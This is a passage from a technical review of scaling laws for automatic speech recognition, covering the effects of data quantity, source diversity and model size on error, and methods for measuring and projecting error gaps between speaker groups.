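Up to 54,486 hours of training data, the error rates in the multilingual column closely follow a power law, with each doubling of the data removing about a fifth of the errors. A power law through the first and fifth figures has an exponent of 0.34 and predicts an error rate of 15.6% for the full dataset. The actual rate was 29.2%, nearly twice as high, although the improvement had shown little sign of slowing over the previous four doublings.

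Radford and colleagues offered two explanations. The model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit fully from the dataset, or additional hours of speech may have had little left to add. The second is plausible in English, where Whisper was close to human accuracy. In other languages, Whisper still got 29% of words wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement, so the limit was probably the model, the training or the kind of speech in the collection.

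Ngo and colleagues saw an even flatter curve with a model of 74 million parameters. They increased its distinct English training speech from 50,000 to a million hours while keeping the total audio it processed constant. Error fell by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. They too suspected that the model was too small to benefit.

Ngo and colleagues also found that removing poorly transcribed speech from the training data can help far more than adding speech. Many transcripts on the internet are wrong, badly timed or the output of an older recogniser. Ngo and colleagues started with 2.01 million hours of English, compared each uploaded transcript with a machine-made one, and discarded the speech where the two disagreed strongly. A 39-million-parameter model trained on the remaining 0.91 million hours had an average error of 20.7%, against 37.2% for the same model trained on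 everything. Error was therefore higher with more hours, so a curve fitted to hours only works if the added hours are like the existing ones.

### The OWLS data experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding speech from a different source. They kept the model at 1 billion parameters and trained it on six amounts of speech, doubling from 11,250 to 360,000 hours. The five smaller amounts were sampled uniformly from the same 25 public collections, so each language's share stayed the same. The last doubling added 180,000 hours from YODAS, a collection of YouTube audio. They used a cleaned version because the original transcripts were very noisy.

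Most languages improved with more data up to 180,000 hours, but many soon levelled off. Korean, Polish and Dutch barely changed between 22,500 and 180,000 hours, then improved a great deal when the YODAS data was added. Chen and colleagues concluded that "data scaling without additional diversity leads to quickly saturated performance."

The experiment has a gap, because the final step changed the amount of speech and its source at once. Chen and colleagues had no version with another 180,000 hours from the original collections. The number of hours YODAS added in each language helps to fill the gap:

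| Language | Original hours | Hours from YODAS | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1,000 | 10,890 | 11.9 times |
| Polish | 300 | 465 | 2.6 times |
| Dutch | 1,700 | 1,193 | 1.7 times |
| Cantonese | 235 | 0 | none |

Korean could have improved because it had nearly 12 times as much training speech. For Dutch and Polish, the new source of speech is a much better explanation than the amount. Dutch training speech had already grown eightfold, from about 210 to 1,700 hours, with little effect, so a further 1.7-fold increase should have done almost nothing if only the amount mattered. Polish is a similar case.

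Of the original 1,000 hours of Korean training data, 970 came from KsponSpeech, a set of recorded conversations, whereas FLEURS consists of read sentences. Adding YouTube speech greatly reduced Korean error on FLEURS. When Chen and colleagues added the same data to the training of the 18-billion-parameter model, its error on KsponSpeech's own test set fell only from 15.2% to 15.0%. The two results come from models of different sizes, but they are consistent with new speech helping most on recordings unlike those already in the training data.

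YODAS improved OWLS because it differed from audiobooks, broadcasts and read sentences. The improvement did not come from YODAS being better training data in general. When Ngo and colleagues trained models on its 190,000 hours of English alone, error was higher than with their own filtered web speech at all three model sizes they tried, by up to 2.7 points.

The number of speakers in the training data also matters. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) finds that with the total hours fixed, more speakers give better recognition than more speech from each. In Mandarin, training on ten people speaking for ten minutes each worked better than training on five speaking for thirty minutes each, despite using a third less audio. With too few speakers, extra hours helped only accents already in the training data. Choosing speakers with many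 different accents brought little further benefit, a surprising result that may not hold for larger collections.

### Interference between languages

In the same experiment, recognition of a few languages got worse as their training data grew. Chen and colleagues mention Cantonese and think the likely cause is Chinese (mainly Mandarin), which had 16,000 hours of training data compared with 235 for Cantonese. The two languages share most of their written characters but pronounce them differently, so a model trained heavily on Mandarin may transcribe Cantonese speech with Mandarin wording.

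The general name for this is negative interference, which *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) defines as languages that share a model's capacity lowering each other's performance. If limited capacity causes it, larger models should show less of it. Radford and colleagues found this pattern for English. They compared models trained only on English recognition with models trained jointly on all of Whisper's languages and tasks, adjusting for the fact that the joint models used only 65% of their compute on English. The English-only models were more accurate at small sizes, but the joint models improved more with size, and the largest joint models were more accurate even without the adjustment.

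English was the dominant language in that test, so the result may not apply to a language with little training data that is closely related to one with much more. In OWLS, enlarging the model from 1 to 18 billion parameters while keeping the same training speech cut Cantonese error from 43.9% to 28.4%, a relative reduction of 35%. Error fell by 23% for Mandarin and by 40% for Turkish, which has no closely related language with more data in the training set. Cantonese therefore gained about as much from model size as other languages with similar error rates, so these figures are not evidence that the larger model specifically reduced interference between languages.

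Adding training speech from a related language can also reduce recognition error. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), some studies found that this improved recognition of a low-resource language, while others found that unrelated languages helped too or that related ones didn't reliably help. Researchers can't yet predict from relatedness whether adding another language's speech will raise or lower error.

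### Hours per language

Another way to estimate the value of data is to take a single trained model and compare its error across languages with different amounts of speech. Radford and colleagues did this for Whisper on FLEURS. Plotting the logarithm of error against the logarithm of training hours gave a straight line with an $R^2$ of 0.83, and error halved for every 16-fold increase in hours. The exponent is therefore

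$$\beta=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 16}=0.25$$

so doubling a language's speech goes with 16% less error. By this rule a language with 10 hours would need 160 to halve its error and 2,560 to halve it again.

Chen and colleagues made the same comparison for OWLS, also on FLEURS, and found an $R^2$ of only about 0.5. Hours accounted for half of the variation between languages, and they decided that no single data law could serve for all of them. The scatter is easy to see among languages with the same amount of speech. These are error rates for the 1-billion-parameter model:

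| Language | Hours | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 75 | 33.2 |
| Luo | 75 | 50.5 |
| Arabic | 75 | 73.6 |
| Amharic | 75 | 117.1 |

Spelling is one reason that languages with more training data don't always have much lower error rates. Spanish and Italian spelling follows pronunciation more closely than English and French spelling does. Italian had an error rate of 13.9% with 700 hours of speech, while French had 17.5% with 2,500 hours. English had more than 36 times as much speech as Spanish, but its error rate was only 1.4 points lower (9.7% against 11.1%).

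A larger model can partly make up for a difficult writing system. Chen and colleagues converted transcripts of Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin to a single phonetic script before scoring, so that a wrong character with the right sound no longer counted as an error. Small models already did well on this measure and larger ones improved on them only a little, whereas under ordinary scoring error fell steeply as model size increased. Much of the benefit of size in these languages therefore came from learning which characters to write.

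The match between training and test recordings is another cause and probably explains much of the difference between the two fits. Radford and colleagues gathered all their speech from the internet with one procedure and kept FLEURS out of training, so an hour of speech was roughly comparable across languages. OWLS drew on 25 collections, so one language's hours might be audiobooks and another's telephone calls. Its training data also included about 1,000 hours of FLEURS, or roughly ten for each language. Most of the training speech may therefore have matched the test for a language with 12 hours in total, but only a small part for one with 80. That would weaken any relation between total hours and error. Swahili, with 12.7 hours, had an error rate of 22.5%, and Lithuanian, with 86, had 75.1%.

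Training hours predict error more closely for Whisper, but it still did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their hours predicted. Radford and colleagues suggest that these languages are too distant from the mainly European ones in the training data to benefit from them, that Whisper's way of splitting text into tokens suits their scripts badly, or that their transcripts are lower in quality.

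Even a strong fit across languages doesn't measure how much any one language would gain from more speech. Languages with a lot of recorded speech also tend to have standard spelling, better recordings and relatives in the training data, so the fitted slope includes the effects of these as well as of hours. The size of the effect is still believable, because when Radford and colleagues controlled the amount of speech in an experiment with the medium model, multilingual error fell with an average exponent of 0.22 over the full range, close to the 0.25 from the fit across languages.

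Across Zolkepli's 50 languages, the number of training clips had almost no correlation with error after fine-tuning, though the cap of 1,000 clips per language kept the range narrow. How a language was recorded mattered more, with error rates about 7 points higher for languages recorded from many speakers in short clips than for those read at length by a few speakers. The test clips came from the same collections, and many unfamiliar voices make a harder test, so this difference doesn't contradict the benefit of training on more speakers. A low error rate on a small language may therefore reflect an easy recording.

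### Fitting size and hours together

Once someone has error rates for several model sizes, each trained on several amounts of speech, a single formula can describe both effects. The simplest multiplies two power laws:

$$E(N,D)=A\,N^{-\alpha}D^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the hours of speech and $A$ is a constant. As with a single power law, linear regression on the logarithms finds the exponents, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The sizes and amounts of speech should form a grid, with every model trained on every amount. If larger models always got more speech, $N$ and $D$ would rise together and the regression couldn't tell which of them had lowered the error. This is why a list of commercial releases is such poor material for a joint law.

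The product formula assumes that doubling the data removes the same percentage of errors from a small model as from a large one, so on logarithmic axes the curves for different sizes are parallel lines. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) provided some early support for this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They found that in four fields, including speech recognition, better models lowered the line without changing its slope. *GSLM2* (2026) reports that, in models that generate speech, adding parallel streams of audio tokens mainly lowered the line, but a new encoder made it steeper, raising the exponent from 0.040 to 0.055.

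An alternative formula adds the two effects to a floor, an approach Droppo and Elibol had already applied to acoustic loss by combining model size, dataset size and a minimum in one law. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) fits a current version to 64 models that predict audio tokens:

$$L(N,D)=3.169+\frac{215{,}886}{N^{0.684}}+\frac{4{,}750}{D^{0.439}}$$

Here $L$ is prediction loss rather than word error rate, and $D$ counts tokens. When the size and data terms are added, the starting point determines whether doubling the model size or doubling the data lowers the loss more. For a model with 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, doubling the size lowers the loss by 0.27 and doubling the data lowers it by 0.05. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens, which takes about the same compute to train, the reductions are 0.06 and 0.14. Once the data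 term dominates, a larger model lowers the loss only slightly, a limit that the product formula does not have.

### The Jamaican Patois law

Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, fitted the product formula to an under-represented language. They transcribed 42.58 hours of Jamaican songs in 30-second clips and fine-tuned four Whisper models on 20, 35 and 40 hours, which makes a complete grid of 12 error rates. The result was

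$$E=158.06\,N^{-0.255}D^{-0.269}$$

with $E$ as a fraction rather than a percentage. Doubling the model's size multiplies error by $2^{-0.255}=0.838$, a cut of 16%. Doubling the hours multiplies it by $2^{-0.269}=0.830$, a cut of 17%. For practical purposes the two are equal.

For the medium model with 40 hours, the formula gives 31.8%, close to the measured 30%. It fits the other points about as well, but the overall match hides a pattern:

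| Model | Error, 20 hours (%) | 35 hours (%) | 40 hours (%) | Fall from 20 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 79 | 73 | 70 | 11% |
| Base | 69 | 60 | 58 | 16% |
| Small | 51 | 44 | 41 | 20% |
| Medium | 40 | 34 | 30 | 25% |

The formula predicts that adding data cuts errors by 17% in every row, but the reduction more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest. Doubling the model's size removed about 15% of errors with 20 hours of speech and 18% with 40. Size and data each became more useful when there was more of the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reduction from adding data grows at every step in model size.

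Zolkepli found the opposite for the omniASR family of models, where moving up a size reduced error more when training speech was scarce. With 200 clips per language, each of the two steps up in size lowered character error rate by 3.7 points. With up to 1,000 clips and longer training, the steps lowered it by 1.8 and 3.0 points. The disagreement may come from measuring the improvement in points rather than as a percentage, or from the longer training, but these experiments aren't enough to tell.

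In the Patois law, the data exponent $\beta$ is less well supported than the size exponent, because Madden and colleagues varied model size by a factor of 20 but hours of training data by only a factor of two. The gap of 0.014 between the exponents is far too small to be meaningful given that evidence. The recordings are also songs with instrumental backing, so the law may not apply to ordinary speech in Patois.

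The hours in the formula count only the Patois songs, not the 680,000 hours Whisper was trained on before. Gu and colleagues measure the benefit of earlier training as the extra speech an untrained model would need to do as well. That amount differs between models, so the apparent value of each new hour can differ too. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, fine-tuned four models on increasing amounts of Luganda. Between 50 and 200 hours, each doubling of the data cut errors by 18% for Whisper small, 10% for XLS-R, 6% for MMS and 5% for w2v-BERT. MMS and w2v-BERT had each already been trained on around 400 hours of Luganda, and XLS-R on about 75, which may be why new speech helped them less. It can't be the only reason, since Whisper also finished with by far the lowest error. A data exponent from one model is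 therefore an unreliable guide to another model's, even for the same language.

Madden and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune Whisper Large. Without fine-tuning, it got 89% of the words wrong, worse than the fine-tuned tiny model, which has a fortieth of the parameters. Their formula predicts an error rate of about 27% for Large fine-tuned on 40 hours of songs. However, Large is twice the size of the largest model they trained, and the formula sets no lower limit on error. The same kind of forecast was too optimistic for OWLS in English.

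Starting from Whisper Medium with 40 hours of speech, the Patois law predicts nearly the same error rate after a move to Large (26.6%) as after a doubling of the speech to 80 hours (26.4%). *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, nevertheless cites the law as proof that more data brings greater gains than a larger model, and uses Medium rather than Large partly for that reason. The law gives no reason to prefer Medium, though Medium may still be the right choice for a system that has to run on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer.

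## Measuring the gap between speaker groups and working out whether it will close

A scaling law fitted to one test set predicts the error rate on that test set. Predicting whether one group of speakers will catch up with another requires a separate curve for each group and a way to measure the gap between the curves. One of the two usual measures can show the gap shrinking while the other shows it growing.

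### Absolute gap and error ratio

The absolute gap is one group's word error rate minus another's, in percentage points. The error ratio is the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal error rates. If a recogniser has a word error rate of 20% for one group and 5% for another, the absolute gap is 15 points and the error ratio is 4.

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a dataset for comparisons of this kind. Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands on their phones, such as asking for a song or dictating a message. They made about 26,500 recordings and reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. Ginjala and colleagues later ran their nine models on the recordings, and Black speakers had the highest error rate with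 every model. For one model from each family, the table compares the error rate for Black speakers with that of the ethnic group with the lowest rate.

| Model | Black speakers (%) | Best-served group (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 (White) | 5.7 | 3.03 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 12.1 | 5.3 (Pacific Islander) | 6.8 | 2.28 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2 | 3.3 (Asian) | 7.0 | 3.13 |
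| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7 | 3.4 (Asian) | 8.3 | 3.47 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6 | 26.3 (White) | 15.3 | 1.58 |

Of the nine models, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error for Black speakers, 8.45%, and the smallest absolute gap. Its ratio is still 3.03 because its error for White speakers is only 2.79%. Wav2Vec2 has the smallest ratio but the largest absolute gap. Its error for Black speakers is 41.6%, so it serves them poorly despite the small ratio. Ginjala and colleagues call this a measurement paradox and describe Wav2Vec2's result as "low-accuracy parity".

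The paradox arises because the ratio divides by a small number. If Qwen3's error for White speakers fell by one percentage point and nothing changed for Black speakers, the absolute gap would grow by one point, but the ratio would rise from 3.0 to 4.7. The ratio can also improve when recognition gets worse for everyone. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio between ethnic groups fell for every model, to between 36% and 79% of its value on the intact recordings.

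Ginjala and colleagues prefer the ratio as a measure of fairness because it doesn't depend on the overall level of error. This makes it useful for comparing models of very different accuracy. But a ratio of 4 can describe error rates of 2% and 0.5%, a difference few users would notice, or 40% and 10%, a difference that determines whether a transcript is usable. The absolute gap shows how many more words per hundred a group has to correct. A report on a recogniser should therefore give both measures along with each group's error rate, as Ginjala and colleagues also recommend. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, a comparison of such measures on Dutch speech, similarly concludes that an average error rate is not enough.

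Each group's error rate is the most important of these, partly because "relative gap" has no fixed meaning. Ginjala and colleagues divide the difference between two groups by the lower error rate, so a ratio of 3.03 becomes a gap of 203%. Veliche and colleagues divide by the higher one, which would make the same gap 67%. A company could make the gap look smaller still by reporting accuracy instead of error. Qwen3 transcribes 91.6% of Black speakers' words correctly and 97.2% of White speakers', a ratio of 0.94.

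The ratio also depends on which groups are compared. For Whisper-large-v3, the ratio of 3.13 is between Black and Asian speakers. White speakers had an error rate of 9.42%, so the ratio between Black and White speakers was only 1.09.

### When two curves converge

Suppose that error follows a plain power law for each of two groups, with group B the worse served:

$$E_A(N)=\beta_A N^{-\alpha_A},\qquad E_B(N)=\beta_B N^{-\alpha_B}$$

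Dividing one by the other gives the ratio:

$$\frac{E_B(N)}{E_A(N)}=\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}\,N^{\alpha_A-\alpha_B}$$

The ratio is also a power law, and the difference between the exponents determines whether it rises or falls as models grow. If group B's exponent is larger, the ratio falls. If the exponents are equal, the ratio stays the same, however accurate the models become.

Group A's exponent is 0.18, the value for English in OWLS, so making the model ten times larger lowers the group's error from 5% to 3.3%. The table shows three possibilities for group B, which starts at 20%.

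| Group B's curve | Group A (%) | Group B (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enlarging the model | 5.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Exponent 0.18 | 3.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Exponent 0.25 | 3.3 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Exponent 0.18 above a floor of 10% | 3.3 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 5.0 |

The absolute gap shrinks in all three cases, including the one where group B falls further behind by the ratio. This is almost bound to happen when a badly served group improves at all. Group A's error rate falls by 1.7 points, which is 34% of its errors. Group B can match that drop by losing only 8.5% of its errors. A narrower absolute gap with a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the group is catching up.

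Even when the exponents favour group B, parity can be a very long way off. Setting the ratio to 1 shows how many times larger the model would have to be:

$$k=\left(\frac{E_B}{E_A}\right)^{1/(\alpha_B-\alpha_A)}=4^{1/0.07}\approx 400\text{ million}$$

If the exponents differ by 0.07, halving the ratio from 4 to 2 would take a model 20,000 times larger. That difference is substantial for speech recognition, but in practice most of the disparity would remain.

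Floors can reverse the direction in which the ratio moves. In the last row, group B's errors above the floor fall as fast as group A's, but ten percentage points of its error are fixed, so the ratio rises. If only group A has a floor, the ratio falls. With a floor of 4%, group A's error would fall from 5% to only 4.7% while group B's fell to 13.2%, giving a ratio of 2.8. Group B wouldn't benefit from this narrowing, because its error would be 13.2% even if group A had no floor and the ratio stayed at 4. If both groups have floors, the ratio eventually settles at the ratio of the floors, whatever the exponents are.

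A researcher can estimate the direction from real models by regressing the logarithm of the ratio on the logarithm of model size. The slope is $\alpha_A-\alpha_B$. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) used this method on text models in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They advise interpreting the slope only if its sign is statistically significant in a bootstrap test, which repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data.

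The test is demanding because the slope is usually small. With exponents of 0.18 and 0.25, doubling a model's size would lower the ratio only from 4.0 to 3.8. Over the 36-fold range from the smallest OWLS model to the 9-billion-parameter one, it would fall to 3.1. Random variation can easily produce changes of this size when the better-served group's error is low, so two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. For example, if retraining the larger model happened to raise group A's error from 3.3% to 3.8%, the ratio would drop from 4.0 to 3.5 with no benefit to group B.

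### What an average leaves out

Average error over all speakers hardly differs between the three cases in the table. If group B supplies a tenth of the words in the test, the average starts at 6.5% and falls to 4.3% with equal exponents, 4.1% with the steeper exponent and 4.6% with the floor. The ratio between the two groups' error rates varies much more, from 3.4 to 5.0. A scaling law can therefore fit the average closely and give almost no information about group B.

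*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) criticizes laws based on one average more broadly. Such a law describes performance for the people sampled in the test set. As a system reaches more people, it also reaches more distinct groups, and the average may hide poor performance for some of them. Developers may not know which groups to check.

Fitting a separate curve for each known group addresses part of this criticism. But Diaz and Madaio also argue that groups can need different metrics, because they want different things from a system. When a child says "nana", a parent may want the transcript to read "banana", whereas a speech therapist may need the sounds as spoken. A single word error rate can't measure how well the transcript serves both, and a lower rate might mean the recogniser has become less useful to the therapist. The argument is conceptual and does not show that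 any particular group's error stops falling. It does show that a claim that performance improves with scale needs to specify the group and the metric.

### A group's own speech and everyone else's

When developers add training speech, the effect on a group depends on whose speech it is. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law that separates the two sources:

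$$E_g=\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

Here $E_g$ is the error for group $g$, $n_g$ is the amount of training data from that group and $n$ is the total from everyone. The constants $\sigma_g^2$ and $\tau_g^2$ set the size of the two terms, the exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast each falls, and $\delta_g$ is the group's error floor. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, data from other groups has no effect and $\tau_g$ is zero. If the groups don't differ in any way relevant to the task, $\sigma_g$ is zero and only the total amount of data matters.

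Speech recognition presumably lies between these extremes. A recogniser can learn English vocabulary from almost any English speaker, but to learn how people with a particular vowel shift pronounce it, the recogniser needs recordings of those people or very similar recordings. Rolf and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this, in which two groups are described by lines with the same slope but different intercepts. Data from both groups helps to estimate the slope, but only a group's own data helps to estimate its intercept.

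As an invented example, suppose a small group's error rate is 20%, made up of 10 points that depend on its own 100 hours of speech, 6 points that depend on the total of 10,000 hours, and a floor of 4 points. Let both exponents be 0.25. Doubling the total by adding 10,000 hours from other groups would lower the error rate to 19.0%, while adding 100 hours from the group itself would lower it to 18.4%. The smaller addition helps more here because it doubles $n_g$, but the result depends on how the 20% is divided between the terms.

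That division varies widely. Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five non-speech datasets: photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and census incomes. In the skin-lesion data, error for patients aged 55 and over depended almost entirely on images from that age group, while younger patients also benefited from the older patients' images. For the book reviews, the total amount of data had the stronger influence. There is therefore no reason to expect the same division for all under-represented speakers.

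The formula also gives the mix of training data that minimizes average error. If all groups are equally hard to learn, so that $\sigma_g$ is the same for each, the best share for a group is proportional to $\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is its share of the population. With $p=0.25$, the best share for a group that makes up 10% of the population is about 15%, because an extra hour reduces error more for a group with few hours than for one with many. Collecting speech strictly in proportion to population would therefore give a slightly worse average as well as a wider gap. Rolf and colleagues also tested giving scarce examples more weight during training, which is cheaper than collecting data. This sometimes helped, but less than a better mix of training data did.

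Using the law to plan data collection is riskier. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and calculated the best mix for a larger training set. On average, the recommended mixes lowered the worst group's error more than equal or proportional sampling did. But across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also reports that, on a medical dataset, small changes to the fitting procedure greatly altered the constants. For some groups in that study there was no curve to fit, because they gained nothing from a larger share of the training data.

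The law also assumes that adding data never makes a model worse. Removing one collection of skin-lesion images, which made up 44% of the training set, improved the model's accuracy on images from the other collections. Mandarin's suspected interference with Cantonese in OWLS would be a similar case. To account for such effects, the law would need a term for each pair of groups, and fitting them all would take far more experiments than most researchers can run.

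### Evidence from text models

The formula for the ratio applies to any model, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on text. DeepMind's Gopher is a family of language models with up to 280 billion parameters. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) measured how well models of different sizes predicted tweets in African American English and in English associated with White speakers. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that come next. Perplexity was higher on the African American English tweets at every size, and the gap did not close as the models grew.

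Held and colleagues ran a larger test with 255 models trained on three collections of text. They measured prediction loss on written English from ten countries or regions and compared each with American English. Loss fell everywhere, but at different rates. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the relative gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian English and barely changed for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English and by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English.

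These shifts are small, since a change of 0.9% per tenfold increase corresponds to a difference of only 0.004 between exponents, but they are large enough to change the order of the groups. With one of the text collections, models did slightly worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English at low compute, and clearly better on it at high compute. Anyone testing only the small models would have misidentified the group most likely to be left behind. On academic subjects, by contrast, the gaps mostly closed. With the same collection, loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions at the lowest compute, and within 5% at the highest. Gaps can therefore close on one kind of task while gaps between dialects persist in the same family of models.

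Held and colleagues then separated the effect of model size from that of data. Training larger models on a fixed amount of text shifted the relative gaps in much the same way as before. Training a model of fixed size on more text lowered the loss for every variety by nearly the same proportion, so the relative gaps stayed nearly the same. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to mean that data may not be the main cause of such disparities.

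That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. Held and colleagues added more text from the same mixture, so each variety's share stayed constant, and they did not test adding Nigerian English in particular. Their other results suggest that representation matters. Across the ten varieties, a region's relative improvement correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with its number of English-speaking internet users, who presumably wrote much of the region's online text. The experiment better supports the conclusion that developers cannot rely on a larger model or more of the same data to close a gap.

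It is uncertain how far this carries over to speech. Held and colleagues left out the spoken part of their corpus because the American recordings were unavailable, so their results concern vocabulary, grammar and spelling. A recogniser also has to cope with pronunciation, and that ability might improve with size at a different rate. The evidence from speech is mixed. Ginjala and colleagues found that the ratio between ethnic groups fell with size in three model families, while the ratio between accents rose in two of them.

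### Checking that a comparison is valid

All these calculations assume that the error rates measure the same thing for each group. Results for Whisper-small on Fair-Speech show how badly that can go wrong. Two teams tested the same model on the same dataset:

| Team | Black speakers (%) | White speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veliche and colleagues | 16.99 | 4.51 | 3.8 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | 18.57 | 10.48 | 1.8 |

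The two error rates for Black speakers are close, but Ginjala and colleagues measured White speakers' error at 9.42% with Whisper-large-v3, more than twice the 3.96% that Veliche and colleagues had found with its predecessor, large-v2. Hallucination can't explain the difference, since inserted words contributed less than one point to the 10.48%. Some long recordings may have been cut short, because Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time and the longest Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute. Words lost from the end would count as deletions. Whatever the cause, the difference makes the near-parity between Black and White speakers for large-v3 doubtful.

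A fair comparison also needs both groups to say similar things. Veliche and colleagues, who built Fair-Speech, gave participants broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and let them word their own commands. They did this because people pause differently when reading and stumble over unfamiliar names. The recordings are more natural as a result, but some of the gap may come from what people asked for rather than how they spoke. Ginjala and colleagues describe Fair-Speech differently, as a set of identical sentences read by everyone, which would rule out differences in vocabulary. Reading the same sentences is better for isolating pronunciation, while free speech better tests how a recogniser performs in use, including on a dialect's own words and grammar.

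The transcripts have to follow one convention. Fair-Speech's transcribers kept repeated and colloquial words exactly as spoken, so a recogniser that omits repetitions is marked wrong each time. It will score worse on a group whose speakers repeat themselves more often, even if every transcript is easy to read. Normalisation can add to the problem. Ginjala and colleagues applied Whisper's normaliser to every reference and every output, which at least treats the models consistently. But if a normaliser covers the informal spellings common in one group and not those common in another, only the first group's spelling differences will stop counting as errors. The simplest way to check for these problems is to read a sample of each group's errors.

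Errors in the reference transcripts matter more as recognisers improve. An expert who checked 200 Fair-Speech transcripts found that 1.47% of words were wrong, which is about half of Qwen3's measured error rate for White speakers. If these mistakes added 1.47 points to both groups' rates, the absolute gap would stay the same, but the true ratio of Black to White speakers' error rates would be 5.3 instead of 3.0. The sample is small and not every wrong reference adds an error, so 5.3 is not a better estimate than 3.0. But the calculation shows that the ratio is unreliable when its denominator is a very low error rate.

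Confidence intervals show how much of a difference could be due to chance, provided they account for many recordings coming from the same person. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups with identical true error rates. Each group had 100 speakers with 50 recordings apiece, and some speakers were harder to recognise than others. A standard bootstrap that resampled individual recordings found a significant difference between the groups in up to 42.6% of trials, when the correct figure is 5%. It treated each group's 5,000 recordings as independent, although they came from only 100 speakers.

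The same thing happens with real recordings. By the standard method, a recogniser made significantly fewer errors for men than for women on one LibriSpeech test set (a ratio of 0.86) and significantly more on the other (1.34). The two sets have only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither difference was significant once Liu and colleagues accounted for which speaker made each recording. Ginjala and colleagues also resampled individual recordings, so their intervals are probably too narrow. Their ratio of 3.0 between Black and White speakers for Qwen3 is too large to be due to sampling, but the smaller differences in their results are less certain.

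Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mixed-effects Poisson regression. It models the expected number of errors, $\lambda_{ij}$, in recording $j$ by speaker $i$:

$$\log\lambda_{ij}=\log w_{ij}+\mu_{g(i)}+r_i+\theta^{\top}x_{ij}$$

The number of words spoken is $w_{ij}$, so the rest of the formula describes the error rate per word. The term $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group, and $r_i$ is a random effect for the individual speaker. The list $x_{ij}$ holds other characteristics that might affect the error rate, such as age or gender, and $\theta$ holds their estimated effects. Subtracting one group's $\mu$ from another's and taking the exponential gives the ratio of the two groups' error rates after these adjustments.

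Adjusting for other characteristics matters when groups differ in more than one way. In Fair-Speech, most recordings by Black speakers came from men and most by Asian speakers came from women, and recognisers made more errors for men. Part of the raw difference between the two ethnic groups may therefore come from the difference between men and women. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, a nuisance factor that raised errors by 11% was present in 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. The groups were otherwise identical, but the standard method reported a significant difference between them in 83.3% of trials, compared with 5.1% for the regression.

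Regression can also show a larger gap than the raw error rates do. Veliche and colleagues applied it to a recogniser from Meta with error rates of 4.90% for Black speakers and 4.03% for White speakers, a raw ratio of 1.2. The regression gave a ratio of about 2.0, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.2. The ratios probably differ because a few speakers with very many errors can dominate a group's pooled error rate, whereas the regression compares more typical speakers. Both ratios are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a report should state which one it gives.

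Finally, the researcher should choose the groups before seeing the results. Picking the worst and best of many groups afterwards exaggerates the disparity, because their measured rates are extreme partly by chance. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves this for several common measures of disparity. Suppose that 21 groups all have a true error rate of 5%, and that chance typically moves each measured rate by half a percentage point. On average, the worst measured rate would be 5.9% and the best 4.1%, a ratio of about 1.5, although the true ratio is 1.

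Ginjala and colleagues compared speakers of 21 first languages and found that Whisper-small's error rate was about 15 times as high for French speakers (14.3%) as for Filipino speakers (1.0%). They included any group with at least 50 recordings. Fair-Speech's participants made about 45 recordings each, so the smallest groups might contain only one or two people.

Choosing the groups in advance also ensures that a trend compares the same groups throughout. Veliche and colleagues compared two recognisers from Meta, the second with about six times as many parameters and far more training speech. The ratio of error rates between the worst- and best-served ethnic groups fell from 2.3 to 1.5. But the first ratio compares Black speakers with White speakers, and the second compares Hispanic speakers with Pacific Islanders, so the fall does not measure any one group's progress.

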